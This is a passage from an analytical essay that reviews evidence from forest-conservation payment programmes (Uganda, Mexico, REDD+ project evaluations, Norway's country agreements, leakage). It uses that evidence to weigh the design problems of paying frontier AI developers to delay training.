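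Enrolment had almost no relation to how much clearing the researchers predicted for each owner. Most of those who stayed out had not heard of the programme or did not know what it involved. Some missed the day when the charity collected signed contracts, and others feared the programme was a trick to take their land. Only a minority stayed out because they preferred to cut their trees. Enrolment therefore depended largely on who had heard about the offer, which probably protected the charity from adverse selection.

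A frontier developer would almost certainly notice an offer of several billion dollars, so the Ugandan result is only weak evidence that selection would be mild among AI developers.

Low take-up would also weaken a payment program more in AI than in forestry. Each hectare left uncut reduces forest loss regardless of what happens to the others, so if a third of owners stop cutting, a village can expect to lose roughly a third less forest. But if two of six AI developers stop training and neither was leading, the frontier may advance as fast as before.

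### Clearing nearby and the price of delay

Owners could have kept their enrolled forest and cut trees elsewhere. The researchers counted trees across whole villages, so clearing that moved to another parcel or a neighbour's land in the village would have reduced the measured effect. They also checked whether unpaid villages lost more trees if they were close to paid ones, and whether the programme appeared to work better near government reserves, where owners could have cut illegally instead. They found no sign of either. But the region sells timber and charcoal to a national market, and the trial could not detect a small increase in cutting across the rest of Uganda.

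To calculate the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, the researchers started from a village-wide effect of 0.368 hectares per eligible owner. They subtracted 10% for possible undetected leakage and a further small amount for newly planted trees, which left 0.326 hectares. Each hectare held 153.5 tonnes of carbon, and a tonne of carbon is equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the programme held back about 184 tonnes of carbon dioxide per eligible owner. Payments came to $0.20 a tonne and administration to $0.26, for a total of $0.46.

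That is the price of delaying a tonne of emissions rather than preventing it. The main calculation assumed that owners would cut trees faster after the programme and make up the backlog within four years, delaying each tonne by an average of three years. The researchers valued that delay at $1.11 a tonne and permanent prevention at $39, using the US government's estimate of climate damage at the time. With a three-year average delay, the benefit was 2.4 times the cost. It would have been 0.8 times the cost if owners had made up the backlog at once, and 14.8 times if they had returned to their normal rate of cutting. J-PAL's *Cash for conservation* (2026), a review by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives a figure of $2.60 a tonne, which is the Uganda study's tentative estimate for a programme that never ends.

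A buyer of AI restraint would also be buying delay, but it could not use discount rates to work out what a month of delay is worth, because that depends on what safety researchers and governments manage to do with the time.

### Enrolling the whole holding

Uganda's rule that owners must enrol all their primary forest is unusual. Mexico's national programme lets owners choose which parcels to enrol, as does the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take land out of production. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) describes an owner of 20 hectares who wants to clear 4. She enrols the other 16, clears the 4 as planned and is paid for land she would have left uncleared anyway.

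A field trial in the Lacandon rainforest in southern Mexico tested a stricter contract on 64 landholders. They had applied to Mexico's national payment programme in 2021, but the government had run out of money. Their applications listed the parcels they wanted to enrol, leaving out 49% of their forest on average. A random draw gave 33 of them a standard contract for the listed parcels and 31 a contract for all their forest. Both contracts paid 1,000 pesos (about $50) per hectare at the end of one year, and nothing to an owner who had cleared any enrolled land.

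| | Standard contract | Whole-holding contract |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all forest cleared | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Share cleared on parcels owners had wanted to enrol | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Share cleared on parcels owners had wanted to leave out | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| Owners who complied | 91% | 71% |
| Total payments (pesos) | 313,400 | 591,000 |
| Estimated cost per hectare of clearing avoided | $2,143 | $448 |

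The stricter contract reduced clearing by 41%, almost entirely on the parcels that owners had wanted to leave out. Under the standard contract, owners cleared those parcels at fifteen times the rate of enrolled parcels, so they evidently knew which land they would need. More owners broke the stricter contract than the standard one, but they were not paid. The owners who kept to it saved enough forest to make up for those who did not.

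The last row of the table is less certain than the rest because the trial had no group without payments. The researchers instead used an earlier estimate from the same region, by Costedoat, Corbera and colleagues (2015) in *How Effective Are Biodiversity Conservation Payments in Mexico?*, to assume that the standard contract saves 2.2% of enrolled forest a year, or 1.1% of all the owners' forest. Adding the 5.7 percentage points from the trial gives 6.8% for the stricter contract. By this estimate, the stricter contract saves 65.8 hectares, compared with 7.3 under the standard contract, and 4.8 times as much forest per peso. If the standard contract saves twice as much as they assumed, the ratio falls to about 2.8, so the stricter contract would still save much more forest per peso, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

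The sample was also small. By chance, the owners who received the stricter contract had already been clearing less of their left-out land, though the main result holds after adjusting for this. If each owner counts equally, instead of each patch of forest, the difference between the contracts is no longer statistically significant. The gain came from owners with more forest than the median, who had more land to leave out.

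### Selling one run and keeping the others

Suppose a developer plans five training runs but has only enough chips for four. It can accept payment to skip the fifth, carry out the other four, and still comply with the contract. Even if it had enough chips for all five, it could use the chips freed by skipping one to make the other four larger.

The equivalent of whole-holding enrolment would be a compute cap that also covered chips the developer rents or that belong to its subsidiaries or partners. Since the Mexican gains came from the larger owners, this rule may matter most for developers with many projects, but it would cost more per contract and some developers would refuse. In Mexico, the stricter contract still performed better even though 9 of the 31 owners did not comply. But with only five developers, the leading one's refusal could make the rest of the deal nearly worthless.

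Landowners in Mexico had listed their preferred parcels in their applications before they knew about the trial, so the lists revealed their plans. A buyer of AI restraint could similarly ask for the training schedules that a developer gave investors or chip suppliers before anyone mentioned payment. The buyer would learn less from these schedules once developers expected the request.

A buyer can measure all of a seller's activity even when the seller enrols only part of it. In *Incentives are effective but insufficient to halt smallholder deforestation*, Charoud, Corbera and colleagues (2026) evaluated two payment schemes in the Colombian Amazon by comparing paid land with similar unpaid land, without a lottery. For one scheme, they measured clearing across each participant's whole farm, so clearing that an owner moved to another part of the farm still counted against the scheme. For an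 AI developer, the equivalent would be to judge a contract by the company's total training compute rather than by whether one named run took place.

### Advances and auctions

J-PAL also reports a trial in India that paid farmers not to burn crop stubble. Compliance was 10 percentage points higher among farmers who received part of the money in advance than among those paid only after an inspection. The advance was meant to build trust and help farmers rent machinery. A large AI company needs the cash less, but it might well doubt that a government would still pay after the next election, and an advance would reduce that doubt. The buyer would then have to recover the advance if the developer trained anyway.

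In a field trial in Malawi, auctioning tree-planting contracts lowered the cost per surviving tree and raised compliance. The result is less encouraging for AI, because planting takes work. A low bid to plant trees probably comes from someone who can do it cheaply, but a low bid not to train may come from a developer that had no training run planned.

The sample in the Mexican trial was too small to settle how well whole-holding contracts work in a national programme. Researchers are now running a larger evaluation with the Mexican government.

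### After the payments stop

The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) re-examined the Ugandan villages using satellite images from December 2016, three years after the payments ended, and reported annual rates of tree loss.

| | Villages without payments | Villages with payments |
|---|---|---|
| During the programme | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| After the programme | 8.3% | 7.4% |

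Owners went back to cutting almost as fast as their neighbours, but they did not cut extra trees to make up for those they had spared. By the end of 2016, the unpaid villages had lost 46.6% of their original tree cover and the paid villages 37.4%. The gap had grown from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points, although the data cannot rule out that it stayed the same. The result is less certain in hectares than in percentages, because the preferred estimate of 15.3 hectares saved per village is too imprecise to exclude zero.

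The share of the restraint that lasted therefore depends on what the buyer wanted. If the buyer wanted to delay cutting, nearly all of the restraint lasted, and the programme was worth about 15 times its cost. If the buyer wanted owners to keep cutting more slowly, most of the effect disappeared when the payments ended. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (2023), a survey of 268 people, some of whom had received payments under the same programme, found the same pattern four years after the programme ended.

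Neither result means that the forest is safe, since some owners had none left when Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues interviewed them six years after the last payment for *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023). To test whether the payments had weakened owners' own wish to protect nature, the researchers offered them packages of tree seedlings with different mixtures of native trees, which are better for soil and groundwater, and eucalyptus, which earns money sooner. Owners in the formerly paid villages chose 61% native seedlings on average and those in the other villages 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

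Smallholders in the Brazilian Amazon behaved much like the Ugandans. *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ project (Pará, Brazil)* (Carrilho, Demarchi et al., 2022) estimates that payments saved 7.8–10.3% of forest cover per household. Clearing resumed when the project ended, but the smallholders did not clear the forest they had saved. CIFOR's *What happens after conservation payments stop?* (2023) concludes that long-term programmes are preferable, because payments reduce clearing only while they last.

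A likely reason the Ugandan owners did not catch up is that their need for money does not accumulate. They cut trees to grow crops, to sell timber, or to pay expenses such as hospital bills and school fees. A family that managed without selling trees last year does not need to sell twice as many this year. A developer, by contrast, keeps accumulating capacity during a pause, which is why a 12-month pause causes less than six months of delay in Gan's scenario. The forest follow-up studies are therefore too optimistic a guide to AI unless the contract also limits the build-up of chips.

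### When the buyer stops paying early

Ecuador's Socio Bosque programme pays families and communities to protect forest and highland grassland, but the government ran short of money and interrupted payments partway through its contracts. The programme's effect had been modest even while it paid. According to *Are government incentives effective for avoided deforestation in the tropical Andean forest?*, individual contracts covered 165,700 hectares between 2008 and 2014, of which owners would otherwise have cleared 5,733, or about 3.5%.

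*What happens when the money runs out?* (Etchart, Freire and colleagues, 2020) followed 63 landowners in the Amazon through a two-year break in payments and compared them with similar owners who had never enrolled. Where the pressure to clear was high, such as near roads, the enrolled owners did not keep up their conservation. Where the pressure was low, they continued to conserve more than the owners who had never enrolled.

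Conservation lasted better in Andean communities after payments stopped. Rode's *When payments for ecosystem conservation stop* describes a study by Hayes and colleagues of 20-year contracts under which communities agreed to keep their animals off the high grasslands. The payments stopped after about five years and resumed only slowly and in part. Before the programme, more than half of community members grazed animals there. The share fell below 10% during the payments and below 5% after they stopped. Grazing also declined in similar communities without contracts, but by less.

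Many of the families had sold their cattle or invested in dairy farming at lower altitudes and in tourism, so going back would have been expensive. The communities themselves had also agreed on the grazing rules and felt bound by them. Even so, about a third of households said that losing the payments had weakened their motivation to conserve.

Sellers seem to keep holding back after payments end when they have changed how they earn their living. A developer that had moved its researchers to other products and committed its chips to customers for several years would take longer to restart training than one with idle chips and a waiting team. The buyer could pay extra for such steps, but it should not pay the developer simply to sell its chips, because a rival might buy them.

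The World Bank warns that if owners keep protecting a forest after the payments end, the forest may never have been worth clearing, and the buyer may have paid for nothing. The same would be true of a developer that showed no interest in training after its contract expired.

### Trials with a few rival sellers

The field trials give good evidence of cause and effect for small landholders who were offered small sums. Nobody could run a comparable lottery among frontier developers. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three to pay. Even if the payments did nothing, there would be a 1-in-20 chance that the three paid developers were the three that trained least.

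The unpaid developers would also react. Suppose two rivals would each have used 10 units of training compute. The buyer pays one of them, which stops training. Its customers and investors move to the other, which expands to 14 units. Comparing the two would give an estimated reduction of 14 units, but total training fell by only 6. In Uganda this error was probably small, because no village could noticeably change the national price of timber. A programme that paid most of the country's forest owners could have changed the price, and the trial's results cannot be used to estimate how much cutting would then have moved elsewhere.

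The landholders also had little scope to raise their price strategically. They could only accept or refuse a fixed price, and no single owner's refusal could make the programme fail. Uganda's owners knew that the programme would last two years, so they had little to gain from clearing more forest in the hope of a better offer later. A frontier developer would have many more ways to push up its price. A buyer could still use lotteries to test contract wording on many small AI companies, for instance to see whether they would accept a limit on all their compute, but it would learn little about the price a leading developer would demand.

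## Forest projects and national agreements against comparison forests

Most forest payments have gone to carbon projects and governments that chose to take part, not to sellers selected by lottery. These payments were often much larger than those in the field trials. To estimate what they achieved, researchers compare the paid forest with similar unpaid forest. The results show how far sellers' baselines departed from what would probably have happened without the money.

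### How a project set its baseline

Verra, a private American organisation, certifies most credits from voluntary REDD+ projects. Until late 2023, the project developer (the company or charity that ran the project and sold the credits) could choose among four approved methods for setting a baseline. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) describe these methods in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. A project area was almost entirely standing forest, so it had little history of clearing to extrapolate. The developer therefore picked a larger reference region that was supposed to face similar pressures, measured its forest loss over roughly the previous ten years, forecast future loss, and assigned part of the predicted loss to the project.

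Project developers could raise the baseline at each step. A 10,000-hectare forest might lose 50 hectares a year with or without a project. If the reference region loses 0.5% a year, the baseline is also 50 hectares and the project earns nothing. If the project developer picks a region nearer to roads that loses 2% a year, the baseline becomes 200 hectares. The project then earns credit each year for 150 hectares that nobody was going to clear, which is 75,000 credits at 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare.

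Three of the methods required features of the reference region, such as slope and elevation, to fall within 10% or 20% of the range in the project area. The fourth set no numerical limit. A project in the Democratic Republic of Congo that used it had a reference region about 650 kilometres away, which apparently had more people and better access to markets than the project area.

The baseline also depended on the historical period and the forecasting model. If a region's annual clearing fell steadily from 300 hectares to 100 over a decade, a baseline built on the ten-year average would be 200 hectares, twice the current rate. If clearing instead rose by 10 hectares a year, from 100 to 190, the ten-year average would be 145. Extending that trend would give an average of 245 over the next ten years. One method fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs almost exponentially in its early part.

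The two most popular methods added a risk map. Software ranked every patch of the reference region by how likely it was to be cleared, then placed the predicted loss on the riskiest patches first. Only predicted loss inside the project's boundaries counted, so a map that placed more loss there produced more credits. Project developers had to test these maps against past clearing, but the tests did not ensure that the maps were accurate. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of nine projects in which the best map scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match.

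To see how much these choices mattered, West, Bomfim and Haya built seven alternative baselines for each of four projects. The table gives the total clearing, in hectares, that each baseline predicted up to a year between 2017 and 2020.

| Project | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| DR Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
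| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

The highest alternative was on average 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 alternatives were below the official figure. Differences in satellite data explain part of the gap, so the table does not prove that anyone deliberately inflated a baseline. But few people involved had a reason to prefer a low baseline. Project developers earned money from each credit, and Verra collected a fee on each one. The auditors worked for the developers and checked only whether a project had followed the rules.

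An AI developer's baseline would be at least as flexible. Suppose the largest training runs have been growing threefold to fourfold a year, depending on which runs and years one counts. Over two years, the lower rate predicts a run 9 times as large as today's, and the higher rate predicts one 16 times as large. If the developer's actual run is 6 times as large, it has forgone training equal to either 3 or 10 of today's runs. Both growth rates might look reasonable to an auditor, but the developer would earn more than three times as much under the higher one.

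### Building a comparison afterwards

Matching, one of the two methods researchers mostly use to evaluate projects, pairs each piece of paid forest with unpaid forest that has similar features, such as slope and distance from a town. Suppose a project covers 100 plots, 80 of them remote and 20 near a road, and loses 2 plots in five years. In the unpaid forest around it, half the plots are remote and half are near roads. Over the same five years, 1% of those remote plots and 10% of those roadside plots are cleared, an average of 5.5%. Applying that average to the project gives an expected loss of 5.5 plots, so the project appears to have saved 3.5. Matching remote plots with remote plots and roadside with roadside gives an expected loss of 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 plots, so the project saved only 0.8 of a plot, and the other 2.7 plots of apparent saving came from its location.

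Synthetic control instead combines several unpaid areas, weighted so that their combined forest loss matches the project's loss before it began. Suppose a forest lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares in the three years before its project started. Over the same years, area A lost 6, 8 and 10 hectares and area B lost 22, 24 and 26. Neither area matches the project by itself, but three-quarters of A plus a quarter of B gives exactly 10, 12 and 14. In a later year A loses 8 hectares and B loses 32, so the combination loses 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 32 = 14. If the project loses 10 hectares that year, it has saved 4. With an official baseline of 54 hectares, it would have earned credit for 44, eleven times as much.

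Both methods compare paid and unpaid forest over the same years, so a fall in beef prices or a new forest law affects both sides of the comparison. A forecast made ten years earlier can't allow for either. But the paid forest may differ in some way the researchers did not measure, for instance because a conservation charity had worked there for years.

### The 2023 study of six countries

The best-known evaluation is *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, *Science*, 2023). It covered 27 projects at 31 sites in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. The researchers built a synthetic control for each site and dropped five sites where the fit was poor. Six of the remaining 26 sites, none of them in Africa, showed a statistically detectable reduction in clearing.

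The samples were too small to rule out minor effects at sites without a detectable one. But even if the average effects were all real, they were far below the baselines. In Peru, the average project avoided 686 hectares of clearing a year and had a baseline of 3,661. In the African countries the figures were 412 and 2,700, and in Colombia 49 and 2,550.

Eighteen of the projects published enough information to compare credits. Their developers had forecast 89 million credits by 2020. Sven Wunder, a co-author, wrote for CIFOR that only 5.4 million of these, or 6.1%, probably represented real emission reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

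West and colleagues also compared forests with running projects to forests whose projects had not yet started. Every forest in this comparison eventually attracted a project, so the two groups should share any hidden features that attract projects. The researchers again found no significant effect.

They offer three possible reasons for the inflated baselines. Project developers may have expected alarming past trends to continue, the rules kept a baseline fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and some sellers may have exaggerated on purpose. An earlier study of Brazilian projects shows how baselines can be too high without deliberate exaggeration. The projects based them on the years before 2004, but government measures after that sharply reduced clearing across the Amazon. Wunder adds that many projects chose forest that was "high and far", where there was already little threat.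 The study can't separate error from deliberate exaggeration, but a buyer loses the same amount in both cases.

### The rebuttal

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One co-author had an interest in the outcome, having belonged to a Verra advisory group, but the alleged errors are specific enough to check.

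They object first to the satellite data, a global map that misses some clearing and reports some that never happened. If the map detects a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly flags a share *f* of standing forest, and both shares are the same in paid and unpaid forest, then

measured saving = true saving × (*d* − *f*)

For wet tropical forest, the map's creators estimate *d* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.002, so a project that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 83. For drier African forest, another study implies values of 0.19 and 0.08. The same project would then appear to have saved only 11 hectares and could easily be mistaken for a failure.

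Their second charge is that West and colleagues drew comparison areas from anywhere in the same country without matching on distance to roads. All the Colombian projects had comparison areas on the other side of the Andes. Three of the Congolese project's four comparison areas were in savanna woodland, and none was in a logging concession, although the project's purpose was to stop a concession from becoming active. Of 30 synthetic controls, 24 failed stricter tests of how well they tracked the projects before the projects began. Removing one filter reversed the result for seven projects. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its comparison to 2,500 hectares more.

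The last criticism is that West and colleagues miscalculated the share of credits that were real. They divided by the 89 million credits that projects had forecast, although the projects had issued only about 65 million, and they made a mistake when converting hectares into credits. Correcting both errors raises the share from 6.1% to 9.8%.

The arithmetic makes little difference to a buyer. In *The REDD controversy* (2024), the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global calls the choice between 6% and 10% immaterial. It also tests the criticism of the satellite data on a project in Tanzania, where the satellite map showed about 7 hectares of clearing a year. Even if the true figure were 35 hectares, five times higher, the project's 2020 baseline of 547 hectares would still be about 15 times too high.

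*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which West co-wrote, responded to the criticism that global datasets overlook clearing. It compared a European satellite dataset with the projects' own maps. The European dataset showed more clearing than the projects reported, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%, when it should have shown less if global datasets overlooked clearing. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different dataset, and the check covered only project areas, because projects rarely report clearing in their reference regions. It still shows that evaluations using better data reach much the same conclusion.

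The criticism of the comparison areas is the most damaging, and it is a good reason to distrust the estimate for any single project. It is less persuasive as a defence of the credits. The Congolese project's only rainforest comparison area was more than 600 kilometres away, but so was the reference region used for its official baseline. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strongly a hidden local difference would have to affect clearing to account for the excess credits in 44 projects. They conclude that such differences are unlikely to explain all of the excess.

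### Where the evaluations agree

An earlier study by the same lead author, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022), is compatible with West's, even though it found a large percentage reduction in clearing. It matched 30-metre patches of forest in 40 projects with unpaid patches in the same country. Over five years, clearing was lower in 34 of the projects, and the average reduction was 47%. But little forest would have been cleared without the projects, so together they saved only 66,754 hectares, about 0.8% of their combined area. Similarly, the project in the synthetic control example above reduced clearing by 29% but claimed eleven times what it had saved.

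Tang and colleagues published a larger evaluation in *Science* in October 2025. According to iDiv, a German research centre where one of the authors works, it compared 66 sites from 52 projects with synthetic controls. Clearing was significantly lower than in the comparison areas at 21 sites and higher at 11. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a risk of clearing more than ten times the study's estimate. Of up to 228 million credits issued by the end of 2022, about 35 million probably represented real reductions. Tang and colleagues estimated that 13.2% of tradable credits were real.

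Swinfield and colleagues pooled six evaluations, including work by all three of these groups, so their result is not another independent test.

| Evaluation | Sample | Clearing compared with unpaid forest | Share of credits supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | 26 sites | Significantly lower at 6 | 6.1% (9.8% after Mitchard's corrections) |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) | 40 projects | Lower in 34, by 47% on average | Not estimated |
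| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 66 sites | Significantly lower at 21 | 13.2% |
| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 44 projects | Lower in 36 | About 9% |

The evaluations disagree mainly about how many projects had any effect. This is partly because matching thousands of small patches can detect an effect that comparing a few dozen whole sites would miss, and West and colleagues note that their estimates for Peru and Africa are about the same size as Guizar-Coutiño's. The samples also differ, because Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had no data for dry forest and so left out several African projects.

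The measured exaggeration also depends on how projects are averaged. The typical project in the pooled data claimed about four times what it had saved, but the projects combined claimed 10.7 times what they had saved, because a few of the largest issuers exaggerated most. Without the nine largest issuers, the combined figure falls to about four times. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more than they claimed. The problem extends beyond forests. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) cites an analysis of nearly a billion tonnes of credits of many kinds, in which fewer than 16% were real.

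Swinfield and colleagues also tried to find out which of the project developers' choices led them to overstate their savings. For 17 projects with enough data, the median claimed saving was 0.95% of the forest a year, against an independent estimate of about 0.2%. Replacing the independent comparison areas with the projects' own reference regions raised the estimate to 0.64%. These regions were easier to reach and already had less forest. One in Peru bordered its project but was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest town with healthcare, compared with 25 hours for the project. Allowing for the projects' less sensitive maps lowered the estimate to 0.35%. The researchers attribute the remaining gap, between 0.35% and 0.95%, to forecasting. The sample is small and the size of each effect is uncertain, but the choice of reference regions and the forecasting both seem to have inflated the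 claims.

If AI developers set their own baselines and did no better than these projects, about a tenth of the restraint they sold would be additional. In the earlier example of a $10 billion contract for a 12-month delay, lowering the additional share from 0.3 to 0.09 would cut the delay from 1.08 effective months to 0.32 and raise the cost to about $31 billion per effective month.

The buyer's choice of seller could matter more than the baseline formula. In Guizar-Coutiño's sample, seven projects in countries with rapid deforestation covered a fifth of the area but produced 74% of the savings.

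### Taking the baseline away from the seller

Verra published a new method on 27 November 2023 and took over setting baselines, according to Third World Network. Independent data providers now calculate the average yearly forest loss across a jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over five or six years. Verra then divides the predicted loss among projects according to risk. The baseline lasts six years instead of ten. ART TREES, a separate standard for governments that sell credits for their whole territory, also starts from a recent average.

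Allocating baselines from a common total removes the choice of reference region and stops sellers from making claims that could not all be true. Suppose a province loses 10,000 hectares a year and five projects each forecast a loss of 4,000. Under the old rules, each forecast might be accepted on its own. If the baselines are shares of a single provincial figure, they can't add up to more than 10,000.

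The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which decides what types of credit deserve its quality label, approved both methods in November 2024. West and colleagues report that some of its technical experts resigned over its decisions on REDD+.

There is little evidence yet on whether the reforms worked, because the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 cover credits issued under the old rules. Swinfield and colleagues consider the changes essential but insufficient. The new baselines are still forecasts, and clearing in jurisdictions without a programme has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors would cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but not if governments join when they expect clearing to fall anyway, or allow more clearing while they wait to join. Verra's method still uses a risk map to divide the forecast total among projects.

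Swinfield and colleagues would prefer to issue credits only after a project's results can be measured against comparison forest observed over the same years. Sellers would then bear more risk, since they could not know in advance how many credits a year of protection would earn. West and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper that a seller could damage the comparison forest to make its own look better, and that a long project might outlast any suitable comparison. An accurate baseline also does not ensure that a project protects its forest. Of 12 baselines in the Brazilian Amazon, only the Suruí project's followed the same trend as its synthetic control, and that project collapsed under illegal mining and cattle ranching.

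A common total is probably the most useful of these reforms for frontier AI. If chip deliveries over the next year can support only ten frontier runs, and five developers each claim to be planning four, the buyer knows that at least half of the twenty claimed runs will not happen. The buyer could set one baseline of ten runs for the whole industry and divide it among developers according to the chips delivered to each, without judging each developer's plans.

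### Norway's agreements with Guyana, Brazil and Indonesia

Norway has made the largest payments to whole countries. These agreements resemble a contract with a leading AI developer more than most forest projects do, because each seller was large, negotiated its own terms and could change its mind.

In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to 250 million dollars for results through 2015. The deforestation baseline of 0.275% a year was halfway between Guyana's past rate of 0.03% and an average of 0.52% for developing countries. A baseline set at the past rate would have earned Guyana almost nothing. Under the agreed baseline, if clearing had continued at the past rate, 89% of the baseline would have counted as avoided deforestation. Critics argue that payments based on such baselines don't buy any reduction in deforestation.

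Guyana did limit its tree loss to some extent, however. Roopsind and colleagues (cited in Guizar-Coutiño et al.) compared Guyana with a synthetic control made from other countries and found that its tree loss from 2010 to 2015 was 35% lower than expected. High gold prices were encouraging mining in those years, so Guyana's earlier rate of tree loss would have been too low a baseline. Tree loss rose again after the payments ended.

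A rough calculation shows how both sides can be partly right. Guyana's official clearing rate under the agreement was about 0.06% a year. If that was 35% below the rate without the agreement, the true baseline was about 0.092% and Guyana avoided 0.032 percentage points. Against the agreed baseline it avoided 0.215 points, between six and seven times as much. Most of the credited reduction was therefore not real, but the agreement still gave Guyana a reason to clear less, because payments shrank as clearing rose and would have stopped at 0.1% a year, far below the agreed baseline.

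Norway pledged up to 1 billion dollars to Brazil's new Amazon Fund in 2008 and had paid about 1.2 billion by 2019. The fund first measured avoided clearing against the average between 1996 and 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres a year. By 2008, clearing had already fallen to about 12,900. If it had stayed there, Brazil could have claimed 6,600 square kilometres of avoided clearing every year without further effort. At the fund's price of 5 dollars a tonne of carbon dioxide, and its assumption of 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, one year's claim would have been worth about 1.2 billion dollars.

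Norway never owed Brazil anything like this, because its pledge capped the payments. But the cap weakened the incentive. When a seller's reductions on paper are worth far more than the buyer will pay, the seller loses no payment by clearing another hectare. Without a cap, a generous baseline wastes money but still rewards each additional hectare spared.

Clearing in Brazil kept falling, to about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, but it is hard to credit Norway's money with much of this, since the government's own measures had started the decline years before. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues cite an evaluation of Amazon Fund spending in the municipality of Alta Floresta that found little effect. In 2019 President Bolsonaro's government dissolved the fund's governing committees and Norway suspended its payments. Clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. President Lula revived the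 fund in 2023, and by 2024 clearing was down to about 6,300 square kilometres. The timing is consistent with payments restraining clearing, but it fits at least as well with each government's attitude to the forest determining both the clearing and the payments.

Norway offered Indonesia up to 1 billion dollars in 2010. Indonesia responded mainly with a moratorium, starting in 2011, on new licences to log or plant in primary forest and peatland. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) compared land inside the moratorium with similar land outside. By 2018, forest cover on dry land inside was at most 0.65% higher, and they found no effect on peatland, which holds more carbon. Because the area was so large, this small difference still avoided between 68 and 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, worth 339 to 434 million dollars at Norway's price of 5 dollars a tonne.

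For most of that time Norway paid nothing for results. The first reduction it agreed to pay for was in 2016–17. Measured against the average of the previous ten years, it was 11.2 million tonnes, or 56 million dollars. In September 2021 Indonesia ended the agreement because the money had not arrived. The two countries signed a new one a year later, and Norway then paid. The first agreement had prompted Indonesia's moratorium, but Indonesia made the moratorium permanent in 2019, so it stayed in force after the agreement ended.

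An AI developer's management can change as quickly as a government can, and the government paying the developer can change too. The Indonesian case suggests that a buyer should seek a lasting rule, such as a condition in a developer's charter or a national licensing law, as well as a set amount of restraint. But one case is weak evidence, and a country might have adopted a rule without payment if the rule required it to give up little.

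### A baseline without comparison forests

All these evaluations depend on having plenty of forest that no one is being paid to protect. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues drew up to seven times as many candidate patches from outside a project as from inside it, and still had to drop ten projects they could not match. Roopsind and colleagues could compare Guyana with other forested countries. There may be only five or six frontier AI companies, and they differ in their chips, staff, investors and business plans.

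The leading developer would be the hardest to match. Synthetic control normally uses weights between zero and one that add up to one, so the resulting average can't exceed the largest value in it. If the leader trains with 100 units of compute and its rivals with 40, 60 and 70, no weighted average of the rivals can exceed 70. Researchers could compare growth rates instead of levels, but they would have few observations to fit. Satellites have recorded tropical forests every year for decades, while a developer may have carried out only a handful of frontier runs, each different from the last.

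The usual check on a synthetic control would also give the buyer little evidence. West and colleagues applied their method to unpaid areas as if each had been a project, to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. With one paid developer and five unpaid ones, the paid developer would show the largest fall in training one time in six even if the contract had no effect.

The reaction of unpaid rivals would distort a field trial among developers, and it also undermines the remedy that Swinfield and colleagues recommend for forests. Suppose a buyer ties a developer's baseline to the growth of its unpaid rivals, and the developer cuts its training from 100 units a year to 60. If the rivals grew by 20%, as they would have without the deal, the baseline would be 120 and the buyer would credit the developer with 60 units of restraint. But the rivals take over some of the developer's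 customers and grow by 50%, which raises the baseline to 150 and the credited restraint to 90. The buyer would pay 50% more because other companies had done some of the training it had paid to prevent.

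## Studies of activity moving elsewhere

Training that moves to unpaid rivals is an example of leakage, which forest researchers have studied since the 1990s.

### How clearing moves

Direct leakage is clearing that the paid landowner moves to other land. Market leakage occurs when a project keeps timber or farmland out of production, prices rise, and owners without contracts cut more of their own forest. *What is a unit of nature?*, an article on biodiversity credits, describes market leakage as the harder of the two to measure because the extra clearing may happen on another continent.

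Researchers usually look for direct leakage in a belt of land around the project. Suppose a project stops 100 hectares of clearing a year. In the belt around it, annual clearing rises from 50 hectares to 70, while in similar belts around unpaid forest it rises from 50 to 55. The extra 15 hectares of clearing probably moved out of the project, so direct leakage is 15%. Researchers in the Ugandan trial looked for displaced cutting in much the same way and found none.

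A belt captures almost no market leakage. Suppose the same project raises the price of timber slightly, and other owners cut another 50 hectares a year across a market with 50 million hectares of forest. If they spread the cutting evenly, a belt of 20,000 hectares would contain only 0.02 hectares of it. Comparison forests don't help either, because their owners may also respond to the higher price.

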